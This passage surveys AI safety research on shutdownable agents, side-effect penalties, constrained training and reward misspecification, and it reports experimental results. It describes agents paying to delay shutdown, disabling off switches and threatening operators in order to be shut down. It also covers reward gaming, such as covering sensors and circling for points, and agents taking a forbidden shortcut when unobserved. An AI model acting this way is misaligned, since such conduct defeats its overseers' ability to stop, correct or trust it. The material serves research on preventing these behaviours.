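Dalrymple points out that the agent has no reason to tamper with its clock, because tampering would make it miss the real deadline and incur the penalty. But an agent that doubts the clock may keep working in case time remains, or take precautions in case the deadline has already passed. Dalrymple also notes that a robot trained by trial and error might never see evidence of rare failures, so these doubts might not affect it. That reply applies more to simple robots than to an agent that reasons about its own hardware.

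John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggested that a ten-minute robot could create a long-lived machine that seizes resources, then promise those resources to someone who helps with the laundry now. The trade could work because the helper cares about what happens after the robot's deadline, even though the robot doesn't. A chain of short-lived agents could have the same effect if each trades with the next. Dalrymple accepted the point. His timer removes the incentives that come from an unlimited horizon, but not those that the environment offers within the ten minutes. He gives another example, a program rewarded for copying people, which will copy their long-term plans too.

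In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) think a timer would help but doubt that any duration is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe. Dalrymple recommends timers for small subtasks within a larger system, where people or another program decide after each subtask whether to restart the agent.

### Agents that want to be switched off

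Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* uses a short theorem to explain why it is difficult to stop an agent from caring when it shuts down. Suppose an agent that makes money for its owner prefers a long run that makes $2 to an equally long run that makes $1. We can then compare both runs with a shorter one in which someone switches the agent off early.

If a utility function gives each run a number, and the agent prefers a long run that earns $2 to one that earns $1, then a short run can't tie with both. An agent that can earn many different amounts will therefore have a preference in nearly every choice between a given short run and a long one. It may have a reason to prevent shutdown when it prefers the longer run, and to cause shutdown when it prefers the shorter one.

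An older approach, *utility indifference*, adds a correction that keeps the expected utility of shutdown equal to that of continuing. Thornley and colleagues object that an agent with this correction acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no reason to keep its off switch working.

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson instead use the preference for a short run. The agent's final goal is to be switched off, and its operators switch it off after it has done something useful. The agent works to get shut down, as an agent with a large bonus for ending the run would. Martin, Everitt and Hutter had suggested a similar use for agents that seek death.

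An agent rewarded for being shut down does useful work only if that is its best way to get shut down. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the agent earns shutdown by writing a good report, which takes 50 steps, the reward is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If it threatens the operators, they may shut it down in five steps, which is worth about 0.95. Thornley and colleagues raise this objection, and add that the agent might try to make sure nobody can ever turn it back on, causing serious harm in the process. Operators could refuse to give in to threats, but they would then have to leave a threatening agent running.

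### Agents with no preference about run length

Thornley's own proposal is to give up the single scale that the theorem relies on. He says an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X over Y, and lacks a preference if it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. An agent can lack a preference between two options that aren't tied. Someone undecided between careers as an accountant and a clown will probably stay undecided if one of the salaries rises by a dollar, even though a dollar would break a tie. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness condition doesn't allow an agent to lack a preference in this way.

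The agent should have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. It reliably chooses a $2 run over an equally long $1 run, but chooses at random between either of these and a shorter run. No utility function can represent this pattern.

A real agent seldom chooses exactly how long it runs. It usually chooses between gambles, each of which could end in an early or a late shutdown. In an example from Cullen and five colleagues, whose experiments appear below, an agent has a 65% chance of being shut down early and scoring 3 for its work, and a 35% chance of being shut down late and scoring 9. It can spend effort to change the chances to 25% and 75%, but the effort lowers both scores by 2.

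| | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Raise the chance of a late shutdown | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises the expected score accepts the change. Thornley wants an agent that declines it, because the change makes the agent's work worse whichever shutdown time occurs. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that POST and some further conditions imply *Neutrality+*, under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different run lengths.

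An example shows why random choice might lead to this behaviour. Someone who tosses a coin to decide between two restaurants, then pays to bias the coin, wastes money, because they could have chosen a restaurant for free. Thornley expects that training would teach a competent agent to avoid this kind of waste. The argument, which Thornley and colleagues call somewhat speculative, also requires every way of resisting shutdown to have at least a small cost.

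### A reward that falls with repetition

Thornley and colleagues train for POST with a reward called DReST (discounted reward for same-length trajectories). The agent plays the same game many times in a series, and the reward for collecting a coin of value v in game i is

b^(N − (i − 1)/n) × v/m

Here b is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier games in the series in which the agent chose the same run length, and n is the number of lengths available. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, puts short and long runs on the same scale. The reward falls each time the agent repeats a length.

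Take b = 0.9 and two possible lengths, and suppose the agent always collects all it can. The multiplier is 1 in the first game. In the second, it is 0.95 if the agent repeats the length and 1.05 if it switches. Over 64 games, an agent that always picks the same length earns about 19, while one that picks either length at random with equal probability earns about 67 on average. Alternating would also avoid the penalty for repetition, but the agent can't do this because it can't tell which game it is in or remember what it did before. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses each available length with equal probability and then collects as much as possible for that length.

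They tested this on a small grid with coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A game lasts four steps, or eight if the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short game and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, and measured two things:

- *Neutrality* is the entropy of the choice of length, in bits. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a fixed choice scores 0.
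- *Usefulness* is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose.

The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button and scored 0.20 for neutrality, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time and scored 0.99. Usefulness was 0.94 for the ordinary agents and 0.90 for the DReST agents. Both learned at about the same speed.

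In a real task, the designer may not know the value of m. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out the division in another test and varied one coin's value while keeping the other's at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. A score of 0.5 corresponds to choosing one length about 89% of the time, so the agents still chose randomly between lengths but could heavily favour one.

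### Tests on neural networks and language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks that had to handle unfamiliar grids. These agents trained for 100 million steps with PPO or the related method A2C. On new grids, the DReST agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, while the ordinary agents scored 0. The DReST agents scored 0.74 for usefulness under both methods, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random helped keep the DReST agents from memorising those grids.

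They also trained language models on written choices. In one example, a model chooses among four options. It can be shut down after 50,000 steps with an analysis that scores 5 or 3, or after 100,000 steps with one that scores 9 or 7. Under POST, it should pick at random between the 5 and the 9 and avoid the other two. In October 2026 the team reported that the order of the options had partly caused some of their earlier language-model results. They repeated the experiments with larger models, shuffling the options and letting the models reason before answering.

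The updated *Towards shutdownable agents* also tests whether training on these definite choices carries over to gambles like the one in the table above, where a model can give something up for a better chance of a late shutdown. A model that satisfied Neutrality would never do this. In a second set of gambles, doing so raises the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. Each cell below gives the result for ordinary training first, then for DReST.

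| Model | Neutrality on definite choices | Pays to delay shutdown | Pays when the gain is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

The models learned the definite choices well. The researchers estimated neutrality from only eight answers per question, so even a fair coin would score only about 0.90. DReST training had a much weaker effect on the gambles, which are closer to what an agent would face in use. All four trained models still paid to delay shutdown in about two thirds or more of their answers.

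The drop might also come from models answering more randomly, which would pull any rate towards 50%. On the gambles with a small gain, DReST took two of the models below 50%, which extra randomness alone can't do. However, the team designed this test after noticing that DReST had its largest effect when the gain was small. The models also still chose sensibly on control questions, changing the shutdown time in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved the work without any loss. The team tried making an untrained model's answers more random, but they became unreadable before they were as random as the DReST model's, so this comparison doesn't settle whether randomness caused the drop.

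Thornley and colleagues say that making agents shutdownable has only a small downside, because DReST adds little training time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that the usefulness score measures performance relative to the length of the run. On the small grid, an agent that splits its choices evenly collects 2.5 coins on average, while one that always delays shutdown collects 3, yet both can get full marks for usefulness. Scoring total coins instead would reward a preference for longer runs, which DReST is meant to prevent. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense because they still do their best for every possible shutdown time. The team plans to test this but hasn't yet.

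Neutral agents may also build other agents, and POST doesn't guarantee that those will be neutral. *Towards shutdownable agents* replies that an exact copy of a neutral agent is also neutral, whereas making a capable agent that resists shutdown would require new training. A neutral agent also wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was building just to avoid an early shutdown, so people would have a good chance of noticing and switching it off. But it could have other reasons to hide the new agent. If people were likely to destroy the new agent but leave its maker running, the maker would do better by keeping it secret, even with no interest in its own survival.

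## How large should a penalty be, and when is a limit better?

A deadline limits how long an agent runs, but a cleaning robot can break a vase in its first minute. Its designer can't list everything that might go wrong, so separate penalties for broken vases, spilled paint and scratched floors would leave gaps. A *side-effect penalty* instead applies to any large change the agent makes, whether or not the designer thought of it. The designer then has to decide how heavily to weigh the penalty against the task reward.

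### A penalty for changing what the agent could do

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a penalty, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), in *Conservative Agency* (2019). Breaking a vase makes every goal that involves the vase harder to achieve, and breaking a factory's machine makes it harder to produce anything that the machine could help make. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many goals will therefore probably keep its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it, even if nobody has written that goal down.

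The designer supplies a set of other reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent estimates Q(s, a), the best return it could still get under that function after taking action *a* in state *s*. It compares this with Q(s, nothing), the value if it does nothing for one step. Its reward is then

task reward − λ × (sum of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|) / (sum of Q(s, nothing))

The vertical bars turn losses into positive numbers, so gains and losses both add to the penalty. The division keeps the penalty from growing just because the other reward functions use large numbers.

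Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a doorway, and a vase stands on the shortest route. The other reward functions are for having flowers in the vase and for having a charged battery.

| Next action | Q for flowers | Q for battery | Total change | Penalty at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk through the vase | 2 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 0.35 |
| Step round the vase | 9.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.017 |

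The penalty for walking through the vase is 0.67 × 8.4/16 = 0.35. If the way round takes four more steps, each with a penalty of 0.017, the extra penalties total about 0.07. With γ at 0.996, the delay also lowers the value of the reward by about 0.016. Going round therefore loses about 0.08, much less than 0.35, so the robot goes round.

Penalising gains in ability as well as losses matters when someone is about to switch the agent off. If the agent does nothing, it will soon be unable to pursue any goal. Disabling the switch would therefore count as a gain compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it.

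Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small boards, each with one side effect to avoid, such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. An ordinary learner passed two of the tests. An AUP agent that had a perfect model of the board and planned nine steps ahead passed all five. A version without a model still disabled the off switch, because it compared its options only one step ahead and most of the effect came later. The agents normally used 30 random reward functions, but five were enough to prevent side effects on the crate board.

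### Too small and too large

In the vase example, the robot walks through the vase if λ is below about 0.04, because the time it saves is then worth more than the extra penalty.

If λ is above 1, the robot never finishes. Reaching the doorway ends the run, after which the robot can't pursue any of the other goals. All the Q values drop to zero, the fraction in the formula becomes 1, and the reward for arriving is 1 − λ. Doing nothing gives 0, which is better once λ exceeds 1. (The small penalties on the way make the real limit somewhat lower.)

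These limits depend on the size of the task reward. If the doorway gives a reward of 100 instead of 1, a four-step delay loses about 1.6, and a robot with λ at 0.67 walks through the vase. To restore the old behaviour, the designer has to multiply λ by 100 as well. Turner and colleagues prove that this works for any positive multiplier. We therefore can't tell whether a value such as 0.67 is cautious or reckless without knowing the task reward.

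One suggestion is to start with a high penalty coefficient λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. But as the board with two exits showed, behaviour can jump when a coefficient changes slightly, so the first useful policy may do a lot of damage. A λ that works in one place may also fail in another. Driving along a narrow tunnel barely changes which destinations a car can reach, but each turn at a junction changes them a great deal. A λ low enough to let the car drive through the tunnel may therefore still be high enough to make it stop at the junction.

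### SafeLife and a penalty that grows

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Cells on a large grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so one disturbance can spread. The agent earns rewards for building patterns of grey cells or for removing red ones. It should also leave the green cells alone, but the task reward doesn't include them.

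Random reward functions over billions of states would take far too long to learn. The researchers therefore let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number. They used that number as the only reward besides the task's own. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could get from each situation, and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty.

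The table compares the results with those of PPO, the training method from earlier sections, run without a side-effect penalty. Side effects are measured by how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | higher than PPO | 28% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
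| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new yellow cells keep appearing | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

The results varied a lot between sets of boards. In a separate series of runs on the first task, the same settings gave 98% of PPO's reward with just over half its side effects. The researchers tested agents on the same boards they were trained on, so the table doesn't show how well the agents' caution carries over to new boards.

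A simpler penalty, for every cell that differs from its starting state, did better than AUP on side effects in two of the three tasks where nothing moves by itself. But the agent consistently earned less reward with it, and usually earned none on the task with new yellow cells. The simpler penalty treats moving a crate and putting it back later like any other change, while AUP only lightly penalises actions the agent can easily reverse.

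Turner and colleagues raised λ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 during the last stage of training, so that the agent would learn the task first and then find ways to get the same reward with fewer side effects. If the penalty is too large from the beginning, the agent doesn't have time to adapt and avoids the penalty by doing nothing, like the car that learned not to use its engine. Raising λ gradually can change which policy the agent finds, even though the best policy at the final λ stays the same.

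The final value still matters. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Agents with four or eight reward functions did worse than agents with one. This was unexpected, because extra functions had reduced side effects on the small boards.

### What counts as a change?

AUP compares each action with doing nothing for one step, but a designer could choose a different comparison. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separates the choice of what to compare against, called the *baseline*, from the choice of how to measure the difference.

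Their own measure, *relative reachability*, counts the states that the agent can no longer reach:

penalty = average over all states s of max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(now, s), 0)

Without discounting, reach(x, s) is the highest probability of ever getting from x to s. Suppose a room has 200 states, one for each combination of the robot's 50 possible positions and the condition of two vases, each intact or broken. Breaking one vase makes half the states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both makes three quarters unreachable, so the penalty is 0.75. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so the penalty was the maximum of 1 whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred, and an agent that had broken one had no reason to spare the rest.

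With either AUP's measure or relative reachability, behaviour also depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Compares the present with | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world when the agent began | the agent prevents changes that others make |
| Inaction from the start | the world if the agent had never acted | the agent undoes its own good work |
| Inaction from now | the world if the agent had skipped its last action | the agent ignores harm that inaction would also cause |

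Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the first fault using a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so under the starting-state baseline the agent takes it off the belt before the customer can eat it. The agent could have reached its own goal in the same number of steps without touching the sushi.

The second fault appears when the agent gets a reward of 50 for saving a vase from falling off a belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. If the penalty is 2 per step and 15 steps remain, keeping the vase intact adds a total penalty of 30, so the agent collects its 50, puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break.

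Comparing with inaction from now avoids both faults, because the agent incurs a penalty for each action only once. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, both with and without its latest action, catches such effects. This method can still miss harm. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would lead to a crash that spills any coffee in the car, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling it.

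The experiments also needed a good penalty coefficient. For each penalty and board, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average score on a hidden measure that included the side effect. A designer can choose a coefficient this way only for side effects they already know about, because the measure has to include them.

### When no coefficient works

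A designer who knows exactly how much harm each policy does may still find that no coefficient selects the right one. Suppose a robot has three policies:

| Policy | Task value | Harm | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Careful | 4 | 5 | 1.5 | −1 | −3.5 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is the task value minus λ times the harm. The careful policy beats the idle one only if 4 − 5λ is above 0, so λ must be below 0.8. It beats the fast one only if 4 − 5λ is above 10 − 10λ, so λ must be above 1.2. No value of λ meets both conditions, so the careful policy is never best. As λ rises past 1, the best policy switches from fast to idle.

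A limit of 5 on the harm in any run rules out the fast policy, and the agent then chooses the careful policy because 4 is more than 0.

A rule that limits only the average harm to 5 still allows individual runs to exceed 5. The robot can toss a coin before each run and choose the fast policy on heads and the idle one on tails. Its average harm is then 5 and its average task value is 5, which beats the careful policy's 4, but half the runs cause a harm of 10.

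The coin toss also explains why the penalty fails. On a graph of task value against harm, the straight line between the idle and fast policies passes through a value of 5 at a harm of 5, and the careful policy lies below that line. A penalty can select only policies on the upper edge of such a graph, where no mixture of other policies does better. If the careful policy had a value of 6, any λ between 0.8 and 1.2 would select it.

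*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a continuous example of the same problem. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit of 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. If the designer drops the limit and minimises cos x + λ sin x, every λ below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. Every λ above 1 gives x = 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x is needlessly high. To know in advance whether a problem has this shape, the designer would have to know the trade-off near the limit, which means solving the original problem first.

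A penalty works here if it applies only to harm above 5 in a run. The fast policy then scores 10 − 5λ, the careful one 4 and the idle one 0, so any λ above 1.2, however large, selects the careful policy. Ramirez and colleagues exclude such methods from their criticism because these methods penalise breaking the limit rather than the harm itself.

### Training with a limit

A *constrained Markov decision process* gives the agent two numbers at each step, a reward and a cost. The best policy has the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most a limit d. The limit applies to the average, so this standard form allows the coin toss. A designer who needs a limit on every run can include the harm so far in the state and rule out any action that could take the total past the limit.

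The *Lagrangian method* trains an agent under a limit by adjusting λ as it goes. The agent maximises

return − λ × (cost − d)

and after each round of training the program updates λ:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (cost − d))

The step size η is a small positive number. λ rises when the cost is above the limit, which gives the agent more reason to reduce the cost, and falls when the cost is below the limit, which lets the agent focus more on the task. If η were zero, λ would never change and the method would be an ordinary fixed penalty.

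The three policies show how this can fail. Suppose d is 5, η is 0.02, and the robot always adopts the best policy for the current λ. It starts with λ at 0 and the fast policy, whose cost is 5 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.1 per round. Once λ passes 1, the robot switches to idling, whose cost is 5 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.1 and the robot keeps switching between the two. Its average cost over many rounds is close to 5, but it never adopts the careful policy, so training ends with either the fast policy or idling.

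The plain Lagrangian method doesn't settle in the cos x example either. Ramirez and colleagues damped the updates, so that λ responds to the current violation as well as the accumulated one, and the method then converged to the right answer at every limit they tested. Damping works because training moves x a little at a time and can hold it between the extremes.

For real training problems, their main argument is that a suitable penalty coefficient is hard to find. In one case, a network could use at most 50% of its parameters. A search over fixed penalties took seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of that limit, while a constrained method can do it in one. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, spread over six orders of magnitude, first as fixed coefficients and then as step sizes for the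 Lagrangian method. None of the coefficients came within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. The Lagrangian method was 84% accurate at the target, while the nearest fixed penalty overshot it and was 74% accurate. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked. Adjusting λ added under 2% to the training time in the first case and about 5% in the second.

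They also argue that a limit makes developers more accountable. If a developer raises the permitted rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 1%, anyone who reads the specification can see the change. Lowering a penalty coefficient can cause the same increase in unsafe answers but look like routine tuning.

### A penalty large enough to guarantee safety

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, instead keep the penalty and calculate how large it must be. They consider tasks without discounting in which every run ends either safely or unsafely, and call a policy safe if it makes the chance of an unsafe ending as small as possible. Their *minmax penalty* is

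(Rmin − Rmax) × D/C

or Rmin if that is lower. Rmin and Rmax are the lowest and highest rewards for a step, and D is the longest time, on average, that any policy takes to end the run. C measures how much the agent's choices matter. It is the smallest difference between two policies in the chance of a safe ending, leaving aside pairs that are equally safe.

Roughly, a riskier policy can gain at most (Rmax − Rmin) × D in other rewards, and its probability of ending unsafely is at least C higher. If the penalty times C is larger than that gain, the risk is never worthwhile. With rewards between −0.1 and 1, a D of 20 and a C of 1, the reward for an unsafe ending must be below −22. If slips reduce C to 0.1, it must be below −220, in a task where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1.

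The formula gives a penalty that is large enough, but a smaller one may also work. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe exit with a reward of 1 and an unsafe exit with a reward of −1, each one step away. The formula gives −2, but the agent already takes the safe exit at −1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' further claim that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe therefore can't be true in general.

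A penalty much larger than needed also has disadvantages. On a small board with lava, agents with large penalties took longer to learn, while agents with small ones walked into the lava. If switching off counts as a safe ending, the safest policy may also be to switch off at once, whatever the task is worth.

D and C are hard to measure, so the agent estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest returns it has come to expect. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, where any collision ended the run. They compared it with ordinary training and with two constrained methods that set the limit on collisions at zero, one of them Lagrangian. The other three agents earned high rewards but kept colliding. The agent with the minmax penalty collided far less often and earned somewhat less.

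The constrained agents failed to meet their limit, so the result is evidence about those training methods on one modified task, not about whether a limit was the right goal. It also shows that setting a limit doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will stay within it. The minmax penalty also treats all unsafe endings as equally bad, so it penalizes breaking a vase as much as hitting a baby.

### When a penalty is the better choice

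Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty because a general rule against side effects has to allow exceptions. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, so a rule against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it. A penalty can let the agent break the eggs and still deter it from breaking the vase. Suppose going round the vase loses 1 in task reward and breaking it counts as a harm of 1, while the omelette earns a reward of 50 and breaking the eggs counts as a harm of 2. Any penalty weight λ between 1 and 25 then gives the right behaviour in both cases.

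A penalty also suits a quantity that has no natural threshold. A delivery robot should try to use less electricity, but there is no amount at which one more watt-hour becomes unacceptable. If the price of electricity is known, the penalty per watt-hour should equal that price. A limit would make the robot refuse a valuable delivery that needed slightly more electricity than allowed. Ramirez and colleagues agree that penalties suit such preferences, and recommend limits only for requirements that nobody is willing to trade away.

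Penalties are also easier to use. They fit into standard training software, and moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and the damping that prevents this adds more settings to tune. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps growing, so the developer can at least notice the problem. An agent that stays within its limit in training may still exceed it in use, although a fixed penalty has the same weakness.

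A penalty and a limit can also be combined. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from AUP's penalty but adjusts λ while the system is running, using statistical methods that guarantee the long-run rate of bad outcomes stays within a limit. The designer chooses that limit instead of λ. The limit again applies to an average, so a limit of 1% permits one bad outcome in every hundred, which may be acceptable for broken vases but not for a harm that must never happen.

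## Why is it hard to write a utility function that says what designers want?

Whether a designer uses a penalty or a limit, someone has to define what counts as success and harm. Experienced people get this wrong in at least four ways. They leave out things they care about, and they give the wrong weights to the rest. They tune the numbers by watching an agent learn, which can mislead them. And they sometimes want behaviour that no reward of the usual kind can produce.

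### Costs that nobody wrote down

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small boards on which the agent's reward leaves out something the designers care about. On one board, the agent gets 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 at every step, and a box stands in its way. If the agent takes the shortest path, it pushes the box into a position that can't be undone, while a longer path leaves the box retrievable. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall.

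If the longer path takes two more steps, ruining the box gains the agent 2 points of reward but loses it 10 points on the hidden score. Without the cost per step (and without discounting), the agent would have no reason to prefer either path, but the step cost makes it prefer the damaging one. The agent likewise gains reward by causing any other harm that the reward leaves out, if doing so saves a step.

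Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning methods for a million steps on each board, and both ignored what happened to the box. On another board, the agent lost 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor was present, and both methods learned to take it when the supervisor was away. On a third, the agent earned reward for every tomato plant that looked watered, and both methods learned to put a bucket over the agent's head, which made all the plants look watered. The researchers had built these faults in on purpose, and the agents had no way to discover the hidden score, so the results show what happens when designers leave something out, but not how often they do.

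A well-known accidental case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, reported in 2016 that they had trained an agent on the game's score, which rewards hitting targets along the course but not finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, but it scored about 20% more than human players. One of Leike and colleagues' boards reproduces this problem by letting an agent earn as much from stepping on and off one marked square as from going round the track. The bicycle rider similarly earned reward by circling.

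A utility function for a real task has to account for many things. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) name eight things that matter in a drive, including collisions, fuel, wear on the car, the law and the passengers' experience. They studied ten published driving rewards and judged that each left out at least one of the eight. For example, a reward that counts progress but not comfort gives the car no incentive to brake gently.

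An item missing from the utility function can also be hard to define. For example, a designer might measure a taxi's progress as the share of the route covered. By that measure, a taxi that always stops halfway is as good as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

### Weights, and the crash rates they imply

Each new item also needs a weight. Few people can say whether −10 is the right weight for a collision, so Knox and colleagues converted the weights into the crash rate an agent would accept under them, which people can judge.

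They compared three trips. In one the car arrives, in another it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, some gamble between arriving and crashing is exactly as good as staying parked. If p is the chance of arriving in that gamble, then

return(parked) = p × return(arrive) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = [return(parked) − return(crash)] / [return(arrive) − return(parked)]

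The left side is the number of successful trips per crash at which driving is barely worthwhile. When staying parked returns 0, the right side is the loss from a crash divided by the gain from a successful trip. With a reward of 1 for arriving and −10 for crashing, driving is therefore barely worthwhile at one crash for every ten successful trips. If a trip is 10 kilometres long, that is a crash every 105 kilometres, counting the half-trip that ended in the crash. To require a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to make a crash almost 100,000 times as bad as an arrival is good.

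This calculation was possible for nine of the ten rewards. Seven of them gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked, so an agent maximizing any of those seven would choose to drive however often it crashed. One reward gives about 5 points for each tenth of a second at 5 metres per second and subtracts 10 for a collision, so about a fifth of a second of driving at that speed makes up for a crash.

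The other two rewards did score a parked car above a crashed one, but neither required the car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the stricter of the two, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that driver and still score as acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate roughly, by multiplying the ordinary rate for that age by 37, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by error in that estimate. One of the nine rewards was written for a racing game, where a crash hardly matters. All nine come from research papers, so we can infer little from them about the software in cars on the road.

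Researchers set the crash penalty low because, with a realistic penalty, a beginner that crashes constantly would learn to stay parked, like the car in the valley that learned not to use its engine. Knox and colleagues accept this but argue that the acceptable risk of a crash shouldn't depend on how badly the current learner drives. They suggest starting training with a small penalty and raising it to its true value, as Turner and colleagues did with their side-effect penalty.

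Another suggestion is to express every outcome in money, so that the designer can add them up without inventing weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, if a successful trip is worth $20 and only fatal crashes count, driving is not worthwhile when it causes more than one death per 580,000 trips. This gives the designer a specific number to justify, but passengers, pedestrians and regulators may not agree on the prices.

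### Tuning by trial and error

Of the 19 driving papers in the review, 13 included shaping terms, such as a bonus for keeping to the middle of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. A car penalized for changing lanes may stay too close to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers closely. Eight of the ten included shaping terms, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy. Eight research teams described how they had arrived at their rewards, and all of them had written one, watched what the agent learned, changed the numbers and tried again.

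In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people an hour to design a reward for a small task called Hungry Thirsty. Most were doctoral students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course on it. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and a run lasts 200 steps. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Participants set one reward for each combination of hunger and thirst, and could also choose the learning method and its settings. The ten participants whose agents did best earned a bonus.

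Here is one participant's reward:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The participant ranked the four situations from worst to best and chose rewards to match, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time. If the food is nine steps from the water and thirst returns after the average of ten steps, the agent earns 0.3 per step on the walk to the food, 1 for eating once, and −1 per step on the nine-step walk back, when it is hungry and thirsty. The trip totals −5.3. Staying at the water for the same 19 steps earns 5.7, so the best policy is to keep drinking and never eat.

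About 83% of the participants described choosing rewards by how good each situation was, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up. For 25 of the 30 final rewards, the best policy was as good as the intended one when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but this fell to only 14 when they were in opposite corners. Of the participants, 97% added shaping, though every available learning method could work without it.

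Booth and colleagues also found that a reward tuned on one learner may not suit another. In a separate experiment, they trained Q-learners with 5,196 different rewards. One of these gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Agents trained with it spent about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps not hungry when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99. When they ranked all the rewards by how well agents learned, the rankings at the two discount factors were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean identical rankings). Some of that disagreement may be noise, since they trained only ten agents with each reward.

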